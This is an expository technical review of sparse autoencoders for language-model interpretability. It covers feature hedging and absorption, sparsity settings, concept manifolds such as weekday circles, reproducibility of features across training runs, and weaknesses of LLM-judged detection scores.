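Suppose a dictionary has room for only one feature, and the data contain two properties, $a$ and $b$, with directions at right angles. On 30% of inputs only $a$ is present, on 10% both are, and on the rest neither is. A feature pointing exactly along $a$ reconstructs $a$ alone perfectly but misses $b$ when both are present, so the average squared error is 0.10. If the feature tilts 17 degrees towards $b$, it reconstructs $a$ alone slightly less well and $a + b$ much better, and the average error falls to 0.07. The feature with the lowest error is therefore mostly $a$ with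 some $b$ mixed in.

A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't fix this, because $b$ never occurs without $a$, so adding some $b$ to the feature doesn't make it active on more inputs. Chanin and colleagues also tested other relationships between the two properties. When $a$ and $b$ occurred together more often than chance, but not always, a strong enough penalty removed the mixing. When they tended to exclude each other, the feature acquired a negative amount of $b$ regardless of the penalty. The feature was free of mixing at every penalty only when the two properties were independent.

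The researchers looked for hedging in language models by adding 64 features to trained SAEs and continuing training. If an old feature had partly represented a property that now had its own feature, the old feature's direction should move away from the new one. They measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement along random directions. The result was above zero in every SAE they tested, from 128 features to 65,536, and much higher in those with 4,096 or fewer. However, random directions are a weak control. Learned directions lie where activations vary most, so some ordinary drift in training would show up more along them than along random ones.

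One case they traced in detail is more convincing. They added a single feature to a dictionary of 8,192, and it came to track stylesheets in web pages. The old feature that lost the most of the new feature's direction tracked "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link stylesheets. Before the addition, "rel" was a reasonable label for the old feature, but its direction also included some of the stylesheet direction.

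Absorption leaves the general feature's direction correct, but the feature fails to activate in some cases where it should. Hedging mixes parts of other features into the direction itself, so steering with it also adds or removes something the label doesn't mention.

The best-known remedy for absorption makes hedging worse. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes SAEs in which several nested parts of the dictionary, such as the first 128 features, the first 512 and so on, must each reconstruct the activation without using the remaining features. A general feature in the innermost part therefore can't leave gaps for specific features further out to fill. At an L0 of 40, these SAEs had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK, a design that keeps the largest values across a batch of inputs. But each inner part is a very small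 dictionary, which makes it prone to hedging.

Hedging adds the specific property to the general feature's encoder weights, while absorption subtracts it. In a four-property example, Chanin and colleagues made the two errors nearly cancel by giving the inner part a quarter of the weight of the full dictionary. In Gemma 2 2B, giving each part three quarters of the weight of the next larger one improved several test scores. They also show that no single weight always works, because the balance differs from feature to feature. The trade-off affects current tools because, according to *Beyond a Bag of Features*, the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs for the Gemma 3 models use Matryoshka training.

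### Too few active features

A dictionary can be large enough and still mix properties if training allows too few features to be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial data from five directions, each present 40% of the time, so two were present on average. One of the five tended to occur with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 (average number of active features) of 2 recovered all five directions. They then started another SAE from this correct solution but with an L0 of 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the features for the other four directions each acquired some of the direction they tended to occur with.

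When the researchers reversed the correlation, the four features acquired a negative amount of that direction instead. This could be common in language models, because most pairs of topics rarely occur together. They give the example of a "French poetry" feature that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter", which a labeller would be unlikely to look for.

They repeated the experiment with fifty directions, of which eleven were present on average:

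| L0 during training | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 (too low) | Every feature mixed several directions |
| 11 (correct) | The SAE recovered all fifty directions |
| 18 (too high) | Many features were correct, others mixed |

At an L0 of 5, the mixed dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary with all fifty correct directions had an error of 4.88. Researchers usually compare SAE designs by their reconstruction error at a given L0, and by that standard they would reject the correct dictionary. Raising L0 from 2 to 11 during training still left many wrong features, while lowering it from 20 recovered the right ones.

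A two-direction example from the paper shows where the advantage comes from. In it, $a$ occurs alone on 40% of inputs and with $b$ on another 40%, and only one feature can be active at a time. Features along $a$ and $b$ leave a squared error of 1 whenever both directions are present, so the average error is 0.4. Tilting the first feature towards $b$, to a mixture of 60% $a$ and 40% $b$, cuts the average error to 0.154. The paper keeps the second feature fixed along $b$. If that feature can move too, features along $a$ and $a + b$ reconstruct every input perfectly, which is the absorption solution from the "short" example. Mixing and absorption both use one active feature where two would otherwise be needed.

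Nobody knows the correct L0 for real models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the average overlap between feature directions, since mixing the same property into many features makes them more alike. In their artificial data, the overlap was smallest at the correct L0. For one layer of Gemma 2 2B, they estimate an L0 of 200 to 250, and SAEs near that range also did best on a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100.

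There is good evidence that very low L0 values do harm, but it is less certain that one value is correct for a whole dictionary. The overlap curve has a long flat stretch in some layers, and the researchers recommend it mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values. Results on spelling also favor lower values. In *A is for Absorption*, the cleanest first-letter features came from SAEs with an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the model's earlier layers and 50 to 100 in later ones, and the best value differed between letters. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that one setting can be too low for some features and too high for others.

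### Concepts that are not single directions

The toy examples so far assume that every property has a direction of its own. Some concepts in language models have a richer shape. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, show the same circle in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. In an idealised version, day number $k$ sits at:

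$$\big(\cos(2\pi k/7),\ \sin(2\pi k/7)\big)$$

Each day forward is a turn of about 51 degrees, and seven turns complete the circle. No single direction can represent the day of the week. Tuesday and Thursday, for example, both have the value 0.62 along the direction that points at Wednesday, so telling them apart requires a second coordinate.

An SAE could represent this circle with four features, two for each axis because activations can't be negative, or with seven, one for each day. If Monday is at (1, 0), then Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78). Rebuilding Tuesday from the axes takes a total activation of 1.40, but a Tuesday feature needs only 1. The sparsity penalty therefore favours seven separate features if the dictionary has room. Labels such as "Tuesday" would then be accurate, but the list of labels wouldn't show that the days form a circle.

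Bhalla and colleagues generalise the linear representation hypothesis to allow for such shapes:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i)$$

Here $S$ is the small set of concepts present in the input. Each concept contributes a point $f_i(m_i)$ from its own curve or surface, called a manifold, where $m_i$ is the concept's value, such as a particular day. If every manifold is a straight ray, the formula reduces to the linear hypothesis. The researchers found curved arrangements for days, ages, temperatures and colours. The model also seems to use these shapes, because its predictions changed smoothly when they moved an activation gradually from one value to another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday.

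Under one definition, an SAE captures a manifold if a fixed group of features, no larger than the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, can rebuild every point on it. In artificial data with 48 known shapes, SAEs came closest to this with about four active features and did worse with fewer or more. Researchers also trained SAEs of five designs on Llama, and none captured the manifolds compactly. Each feature covered a local patch, and many patches overlapped. On the manifold for years, some features tracked the last digit, so they were active once every ten years, while others tracked the decade.

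Bhalla and colleagues warn that someone who looks at a single feature covering one patch of a curve may find no meaning in it, or a spurious one. For example, the top passages for a hypothetical feature that covers temperatures from 18 to 24 degrees would mention picnics, open windows and comfortable offices, and a labeller might well call the feature "pleasant conditions". But the model may have no variable for pleasantness there, only one for temperature, and the feature covers part of its range. The warning follows from the geometry, and Bhalla and colleagues did not measure how often labellers make this mistake. They also suggest that patches help explain why dictionaries change when researchers repeat the training, because a curve can be divided up in many equally good ways.

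Putting the patches back together is possible but unreliable. Features that cover neighbouring stretches needn't point in similar directions, so grouping features by direction failed. The researchers had more success with a model from physics, the Ising model, which describes which features are active together:

$$\log p(s) = c + \sum_i s_i\Big(h_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j \neq i} J_{ij}\,s_j\Big)$$

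Here $p(s)$ is the probability of a pattern $s$ of active and inactive features, $c$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the ½ corrects for the sum counting every pair twice. Each $s_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is active and −1 if it is not, and $h_i$ accounts for how often it is active overall. $J_{ij}$ is positive if two features tend to be active together and negative if they exclude each other, after allowing for all the other features. Seven weekday features would have strongly negative $J_{ij}$ with one another, which is a clue that they belong together. This method recovered the manifolds for temperature and colour, and one for political bias. But the comparison of grouping methods used only three manifolds with three features each, and Bhalla and colleagues describe grouping after training as a workaround.

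### Every design presupposes a geometry

The shape of a concept also matters because each SAE design can match only certain shapes. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives this from the encoder. An encoder computes a weighted sum for each feature and then, in the simplest designs, replaces the list of sums with the closest list that the design allows. ReLU allows any list without negative numbers. Top-k also limits how many entries can be nonzero.

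This second step determines the shape of the region where a feature can be active. JumpReLU features, like ReLU ones, are active on one side of a flat boundary, so they can match only concepts that such a boundary separates from everything else. Top-k features are active in wedges that spread out from the origin, so they can match only concepts that differ in angle.

Suppose a model stores quantity as distance along one direction, with "few" at 1, "several" at 2 and "many" at 3. A ReLU feature is active only on one side of a flat boundary, so it can't be active on "several" without also being active on "few" or "many". A Top-k SAE without offsets can't isolate "several" either, because all three points lie in the same direction from the origin. A labeller might find a feature for "more than a few" and conclude that the model doesn't distinguish "several" from "many".

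The designs also differ in how they handle concepts with different numbers of dimensions. The circle of days takes up two dimensions, while a yes-or-no property such as truth may need only one. ReLU and JumpReLU can use more features for some inputs than for others. Top-k uses the same number for every input, which assumes that every concept needs about the same number of features. Hindupur and colleagues tested SAEs on data ranging from simple artificial examples to the activations of real models, and found that the SAEs missed concepts that lacked the geometry their designs assumed. They then built SpaDE, which allows for curved boundaries and varying numbers of dimensions, and it found concepts that the other designs had missed.

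The days of the week, which lie on a circle, show the effect on a real model. A straight line can separate any point on a circle from the others, so the circle doesn't prevent a ReLU SAE from having a "Wednesday" feature. But Bhalla and colleagues mapped which feature was strongest in each part of the space around the circle, and the results differed between SAEs trained on the same model. The SAE with a sparsity penalty divided the space with straight cuts, while the Top-k SAE divided it into angular slices. Because the features depend on the SAE as well as the model, the absence of a feature for a concept in one dictionary is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

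### Categories in the data or variables in the model

Even a dictionary that suits the geometry may describe the data better than it describes the model. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, argues this with an imaginary network that draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers turn the user's request into fifty numbers for attributes such as furriness, size and tail length, and the next thirty use these numbers to draw the picture. These later layers have no variable for "giraffe" and draw one whenever the fifty attributes take suitable values.

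If an SAE is trained on the later layers while people ask for many kinds of animals, Bushnaq expects it to find features such as "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger dictionary to add features such as "fat giraffe". Each label would be accurate, since its feature would be active on exactly the right requests. But someone who relied on the labels would wrongly conclude that the network draws by looking up animals. They would also fail to predict that setting the fifty numbers to suitable values makes the network draw a unicorn, even if it has never seen one.

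The sparsity penalty makes this outcome likely. Suppose an animal's activation has length 1 and all fifty attributes contribute equally. Each attribute then has a magnitude of $1/\sqrt{50}$, or about 0.14, so representing the animal with fifty attribute features takes a total activity of about 7.1. A single "giraffe" feature takes a total activity of 1. Bushnaq adds that useful summary variables are generally not sparse. Size, for example, applies to every animal and is useful because it combines freely with the other attributes.

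One reply was that language models, unlike the animal network, perform a huge number of tasks but only a few on any given input, so even variables that are always in use within one task are rarely in use overall. An SAE must also fit all those tasks into one dictionary, where fifty attribute features take up much less space than a thousand animal features. The space saved may outweigh the disadvantage of having more features active at once. This is reasonable for small dictionaries, but it gets weaker as they grow, and Templeton and colleagues used one with room for 34 million features.

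Another reply tested whether SAEs only pick up categories in the data. If so, they should find similar features in an untrained network that processes the same text. A group including Aaron Mueller and David Bau trained SAEs on Pythia-70M and on a copy with random weights. The features from the random copy looked much worse. The best responded to single tokens, such as "man", and most were active on over 10% of tokens with no obvious pattern. When the group kept the trained word embeddings and randomised everything else, the best features covered a few related tokens, such as "make", "makes" and "making".

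This shows that good features depend on what the network has learned, which rules out the simplest version of the worry. It doesn't answer the giraffe argument, because the animal network also learned its fifty attributes through training, and those attributes place all the giraffes close together for an SAE to find.

Bushnaq later described a model that uses both kinds of variable. Some of its circuits look up facts about elephants along an elephant direction. Others read the size direction, which the model also uses for houses and economies. The thousand animals and fifty attributes are all model variables, but no dictionary can give all of them their proper values. The animal features alone sum to the whole activation, and so do the attribute features, so a dictionary containing both would sum to twice the activation. Halving every value would correct the total, but then no feature would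 have the value that the circuits read.

David Chanin, one of the researchers who described absorption, objected that such a model doesn't represent an elephant separately from its attributes, so it couldn't distinguish a tiny, furry, pink elephant without a trunk from a rabbit with the same attributes. He considers the attributes the real variables and "elephant" only a common combination of them. Bushnaq answered that some combinations are special because particular circuits use them, and that describing the model by attributes alone would make those circuits very hard to recognise. Their disagreement is about how later parts of the network use an activation, but a standard SAE is trained only to reconstruct the activation itself.

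## Whether the same features return when training is repeated

When researchers train a new SAE on the same model, they often do not find the same features again, even though a label such as "Arabic script" suggests a fixed part of the model. Training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed, and the loss has many local optima (solutions that no small change improves), so two runs on the same data can end with different dictionaries. Changing the dictionary's size or the training text also changes the features. Some features do return almost every time, and there is now a theory of why they should.

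### Another random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs that differed only in their seed on one layer of the language model Pythia 160M. Both had 32,768 features and processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so comparing two dictionaries starts with pairing up their features. Paulo and Belrose measured how alike two features are by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity, once for the encoder weights and once for the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both similarities were at least 0.7.

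Only 42% of the features were shared between training runs. For an SAE with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of the unshared features still had labels that predicted their activity well. In one run, a language model described a feature as active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The label's detection score was 0.865. The feature matched to it in the other run responded to characters inside longer, often non-English words. Paulo and Belrose picked this example for its high score, and features shared by more runs had better scores on average.

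Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once. They counted a feature as returning in another run if that run had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's own. On average, a feature returned in about 75% of the other 95 runs. The researchers call features stable if they returned in at least 95% of the runs, and unstable if they returned in at most 5%. By this measure, 52% of features were stable and about 10% were unstable. Training on more text reduced the unstable share at first, but it levelled off at about 8%.

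The unstable features also mattered less to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing randomly chosen stable features from the reconstruction did far more damage to it and to GPT-2's predictions than removing four times as many unstable ones. They removed more unstable features because those are active less often. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart from their labels alone with 88% accuracy. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones.

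Together, the unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, although their individual directions changed, so they were not random noise. To show how this can happen, the researchers built artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but a feature in the plane returned only about a quarter of the time. Each run found the plane but divided it differently, much as Bhalla and colleagues suggest happens with curves. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

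### Another dictionary size

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, several narrower features often replace a single broader one. This is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. A larger dictionary had three features in its place: one active on letters in base64 text, one on digits, and one on base64 that encoded readable text. "Base64" was a good label for the original feature, but someone looking for "the base64 feature" in the larger dictionary would have to choose among three.

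*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, by Leask and colleagues, tests whether larger dictionaries only split the features of smaller ones. The researchers trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features, and moved features between them, which they call stitching. If copying a feature from a larger dictionary into a smaller one improves the reconstruction, the feature has added information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. For example, adding "base64 digits" to a dictionary that has "base64" would make the reconstruction overshoot on digits, so the new features have to replace the old one.

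Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers used cosine similarity as a shortcut. They had first checked that a feature tended to improve the smaller dictionary when added if its similarity to everything already there was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 features in their second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smallest. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. Small dictionaries therefore miss some things entirely and describe others coarsely.

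Large dictionaries have the opposite problem, because they can combine properties that smaller ones keep separate. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, a dictionary with six features needs two of them to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine features can have a feature for each combination, so it needs only the "blue square" feature, which lowers the sparsity penalty.

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 features and used about four to rebuild each direction. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into parts including scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given the labels of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original feature from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

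The parts are meaningful, but they explained only 55% of the variance in the original directions, so the Einstein feature may also contain something specific to Einstein. Someone also had to choose the meta-SAE's sparsity setting and size, so there is no more reason to treat its features as basic units than those of an ordinary SAE. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and picking the one that suits the task.

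### Measuring agreement between dictionaries

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper they later revised as *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), argue that researchers should report consistency between runs alongside reconstruction and sparsity. Their measure is the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries with $m$ features each, it is:

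$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{m}\,\max_{\sigma}\,\sum_{i=1}^{m} \big|\cos(a_i,\, b_{\sigma(i)})\big|$$

Here $a_i$ is a decoder direction from the first dictionary, and $\sigma$ is a pairing that gives it a partner $b_{\sigma(i)}$ in the second. The formula takes the best one-to-one pairing and averages the similarities. Suppose two dictionaries have three features each, with these similarities:

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $b_3$ |
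|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| $a_2$ | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| $a_3$ | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Both $a_1$ and $a_2$ are closest to $b_1$, but only one of them can be paired with it. Pairing $a_1$ with $b_1$ leaves $a_2$ with a poor match, and the average is at most (0.90 + 0.30 + 0.40)/3 = 0.53. The best pairing matches $a_2$ with $b_1$ and $a_1$ with $b_2$, so the PW-MCC is (0.80 + 0.85 + 0.40)/3 = 0.68.

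Song and colleagues reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80 with Top-k SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M, using 16,384 features and 500 million tokens. For each SAE design, they tried a range of settings and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC across three runs. An SAE tuned for something other than consistency could therefore score lower.

A PW-MCC of 0.80 is compatible with a low share of matching features. If half the pairs have a similarity of 1 and half have 0.6, the average is 0.80, but only 50% pass a cutoff of 0.7. The average would also be 0.80 if every pair had a similarity of 0.8, but then all of them would pass. Most of the actual pairs were fairly close, with 83% above 0.58, so the different scoring method probably doesn't fully explain the gap between this result and the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found.

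Two dictionaries can also disagree when both are accurate. In one artificial test, Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 features for data built from 80 directions. Its features had a similarity of 0.95 to the true directions but only 0.77 to the features from other runs. Because there were more features than directions, several features could match the same direction, and different runs ended up with different selections of features.

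### The case for stable features

The best case that some features are real units comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They start from a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis, which they adopt as a postulate:

$$f(x) = A\,z(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's activation for input $x$, and the columns of $A$ are the directions of $M$ basic features, called atoms. The vector $z(x)$ lists how strongly each atom is present. At most $K$ atoms are present in any input. The directions must also be different enough that the activation determines which atoms are present and how strongly.

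From this they prove that the atoms are unique. Any dictionary of the same size that also describes every activation exactly, with at most $K$ features active at once, must be the same dictionary in a different order. No exact dictionary can have a limit lower than $K$, and one with even one fewer entry must sometimes use at least $2K$ features at once.

The proof needs a condition called richness. Every set of $K$ atoms must occur together somewhere, and their strengths must vary too freely for any finite collection of simpler patterns to cover all the cases. For example, a single "blue square" direction describes blue and square perfectly if they always occur with equal strength, but a single direction can't describe both an input that is strongly blue and weakly square and another that is the reverse.

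Real concepts often break this condition. A shape can't be both entirely red and entirely blue, and a text about Einstein is also about a scientist. A network that represents only a thousand animals uses only a thousand combinations of its fifty attributes, so the theorem doesn't settle the argument over Bushnaq's giraffes.

The theorem also assumes a perfect dictionary, which no SAE is. Peng and colleagues address this with what they call the recovery principle, which covers dictionaries that are too small and only approximate. Number the atoms from most to least common, and let $p_i$ be the share of inputs that contain atom $i$. A dictionary with $m$ features recovers atom $i$ if

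$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

for some constant $C$. In words, an atom must be common compared with the combined frequency of all the atoms that come after the first $m$. A larger dictionary makes that sum smaller, so it recovers more atoms and keeps the common ones. The result requires a suitable sparsity setting and a reconstruction error close to the best possible. It also requires that no atom almost always brings another with it, though a separate theorem covers simple hierarchies, in which a specific atom never occurs without a general one.

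Peng and colleagues illustrate the intuition with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. A single word for "sidewalk-tree" would be useful, but to describe a tree on its own, the person would need another word that removes the sidewalk. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more efficient, and other people would arrive at the same two words.

If frequencies fall off as $1/i^2$, making the dictionary four times larger only doubles the number of atoms it is guaranteed to recover. Peng and colleagues got much better recovery in simulations than the theorem guarantees, and they suspect that a stronger theorem is possible.

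They tested the theory on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one list of numbers, which people use mainly to search for and compare texts. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on about 90 million texts. They counted two features as matching if their directions had a similarity of at least 0.7.

The theory predicts that common features persist as dictionaries grow. Of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries, 73% (Gemini) and 69% (Nemotron) had a match in all five larger dictionaries. Matching features by their activity on real texts instead of by their directions gave 60% and 66%.

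Features that are common in both datasets should also reappear when the training data changes. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text, such as sources with and without Wikipedia material, shared 26% to 59% of their features. As a baseline, Peng and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions where data varies most. At most 15% of those directions were shared, and typically about 1%, so similar data alone doesn't explain the overlap between the SAE dictionaries.

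The most surprising prediction concerns feature splitting. A general feature that disappears as the dictionary grows should return if the dictionary grows further. In the Gemini model, the researchers followed the feature that best detected words starting with "a":

| Dictionary size | Active on "ab" words | Active on "ap" words | Active on "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
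| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues explain this by comparing the features of smaller dictionaries to molecules, which combine several atoms. Suppose a model has atoms for "pet", "dog" and "cat". A dictionary with room for one feature learns a mixture that is active on all pets. With room for two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no feature covers pets in general. With room for three, it can learn each atom separately. Molecules also explain why some features seem to have several meanings. One feature in a 4,096-feature dictionary was active on mathematical transforms and on questions about the Transformers films. The largest dictionary had a separate feature for each.

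The dip disappeared when the researchers let smaller dictionaries use as many active features as the largest one. Splitting in these models therefore seems to result mainly from an overly strict sparsity setting, which supports Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's argument.

### Why the results differ

The findings disagree partly because they come from different kinds of models. Peng and colleagues studied embeddings, which summarize a whole text, while the evidence for instability comes from the inner layers of language models, which hold an activation for every token. Many of the unstable features in GPT-2 responded to word fragments and punctuation, which probably matter less in an embedding. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the layers of language models next.

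But embedding models have unstable features too. When Peng and colleagues changed only the seed for Gemini, 92% of features had a match at a dictionary size of 512, 87% at 4,096 and 54% at 32,768. Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap in larger dictionaries. The 73% of Gemini features that persisted from the 4,096-feature dictionary total 2,974, equal to only about 2% of the 131,072 features in the largest dictionary.

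The measured share of features that return depends just as much on how a match is defined. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B already came close to the reference in reconstruction. For 67% of its features, pairing by encoder and pairing by decoder gave the same partner in the reference, but only 2% also had similarities above 0.7. With 50 million tokens, the figures were 83% and 29%.

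Partners that fail the stricter test can have very different meanings. In a ReLU SAE, a feature for medical topics such as cancer had a partner for mathematical expressions and code, with a similarity of around 0.5. Even these figures may overstate stability, because the SAEs may have started from the same random weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the features have the same index number in both dictionaries, which suggests a shared starting point. Paulo and Belrose learned that all the Gemma Scope SAEs also share one seed, so agreement among them is weaker evidence of stability than it seems.

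A cutoff of 0.7 isn't very strict either. If two directions of length 1 have a similarity of 0.7, about half of one direction's squared length ($0.7^2 = 0.49$) lies along the other. The remaining half could contain other properties, such as those that hedging mixes in. Leask and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.4 for Gemma Scope, where the shared portion is only 16%.

The effect of sparsity is harder to interpret. In several studies, dictionaries were less reproducible when more features could be active at once. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the number of active features from 32 to 80, the share of stable features fell from 62% to 50%. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable with 64 active at once, 56% with 128 and almost none with 256. Yet Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated that the right number of active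 features for one layer of Gemma 2 2B is 200 to 250. Peng and colleagues likewise suspect that the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries allowed too few active features, because related features, such as those for the Golden Gate Bridge and Alcatraz, pointed in similar directions.

These results are compatible, because a sparsity setting that is too strict could make every run mix the same properties in the same way. Choosing the sparsity that gives the most agreement could then favor a dictionary that is reproducible but wrong. Song and colleagues suggest using PW-MCC to choose the setting, because in their artificial data the score fell when sparsity was either too strict or too loose. But in the GPT-2 dictionaries, stability fell with every increase in the setting.

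Researchers also disagree about which SAE design is most stable. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81% of features were stable in a ReLU SAE, compared with 52% in a Top-k SAE with similar sparsity, although the ReLU version reconstructed activations less accurately. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with ReLU. Song and colleagues found the opposite, partly because their ReLU SAE had many rarely active features.

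Studies agree more that rare features return less often. In the Pythia dictionaries that Song and colleagues trained, the average similarity between partners was 0.51 for the rarest group of features and 0.96 for the most common. In the larger dictionaries that Peng and colleagues tested, a randomly chosen persistent feature was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80% to 92% of the time. Frequency was a weaker guide in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, where the corresponding figure was 61%. Combining six statistics from a single training run raised it to 87%, so researchers may be able to estimate which features will return without training many SAEs.

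Larger dictionaries mostly add rare features, so a feature picked at random from a very large dictionary is less likely to return when training is repeated, even if the theory of atoms is right about the common ones.

### Stable features with the wrong name

Even a feature that returns in every run can have the wrong label. Suppose the "code error" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet appeared in a hundred dictionaries, but the examples shown to a labeller each time were all misspelt code. The label might then be "typo" every time. Repeating the training tests whether the direction returns, but it doesn't give the labeller new kinds of examples.

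The same problem affects evidence from the labels. Song and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity of paired features' labels from 1 to 10. The average was 8.3 for the pairs with the most similar directions and 1.7 for those with the least similar. Similar directions therefore tend to get similar labels, but a labeller who mislabels one feature will probably mislabel a near copy in the same way.

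Some mismatches between a feature and its label may recur with every seed, because the training objective causes them. Absorption, for example, can lower the sparsity penalty in every run. Song and colleagues warn that consistent dictionaries can still produce explanations that are plausible but unfaithful to the model.

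## What interpretability scores measure and what they miss

Repeated training runs can fail to expose a wrong label, so researchers also test labels directly, usually with a detection score. Papers often report the average score as evidence that an SAE has found meaningful features. But a label can score well and still fail on texts outside the test, and researchers have also found high scores after replacing part of the model or the SAE with random numbers.

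### A detection score, step by step

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a typical version of the test. They picked 200 features at random from each SAE. For each one, they collected up to 15 of the texts that activated it most, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, briefly described what those texts had in common. A separate GPT-4o-mini judge then used the description to predict whether each of 100 texts activated the feature. Fifty of them did, some strongly and some weakly, and the rest were random texts that did not.

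Let $r$ be the share of the activating texts that the judge accepts, and $q$ the share of the other texts that it wrongly accepts. The score is:

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,r + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - q)$$

The weak point is $q$. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which an explanation covering every "stop" gets a high score. Suppose that 1% of passages contain "stop", and that a tenth of those contain one of the two phrases, each equally often. A judge who applies the label perfectly would then get these scores:

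| Label | 50 random inactive texts | 50 inactive texts containing "stop" |
|---|---|---|
| "don't stop" or "can't stop" (correct) | 100% | 100% |
| "stop" (too broad) | 99.5% | 50% |
| "don't stop" (too narrow) | 75% | 75% |

With random texts, the broad label scores less than one text in a hundred below the correct label, even though the feature activates on only one in ten passages that fit the broad label. The narrow label scores 25 texts in a hundred below the correct one. In EleutherAI's terms, the test measures recall (how many activating texts the label covers) much better than precision (how many of the texts it covers are activating). *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* makes the same criticism of the older scoring method of Bills and colleagues, and warns that the problem gets worse in larger dictionaries because their features are rarer and more specific.

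The mix of texts also affects what a score means. The standard test in *SAEBench* uses ten random texts and four that activate the feature. A judge who always answers "no", without reading the label, would get about 71% of these right, but only 50% in the test that Korznikov and colleagues used. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports an average of 0.839 on the *SAEBench* test for a widely used Gemma Scope SAE. That is fewer than 12 correct answers out of 14, compared with ten for the judge who always answers "no".

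One remedy is to include harder negatives, meaning inactive texts that a loose label would wrongly cover. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, searched for inactive sentences similar to the activating ones and found that these exposed biases in existing labelling methods. They also had the labeller revise its explanations repeatedly, and allowed explanations with several parts for features that respond to more than one thing. McCann's proposed discrimination scoring would likewise use texts that activate a similar feature.

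A low score against hard negatives can also mislead. The label "stop" scores 50% in the right-hand column, no better than chance, but it still rules out 99% of all passages. Reporting both columns would be more informative than reporting either alone.

Random negatives remain common. *DECODE*, from November 2026, gives each feature three explanations and scores each one in three ways, always against randomly sampled inactive examples. It treats agreement among the scores as a sign that an explanation meets independent criteria. But all three scores share the weakness of random negatives, so they could easily agree on a label that is too broad.

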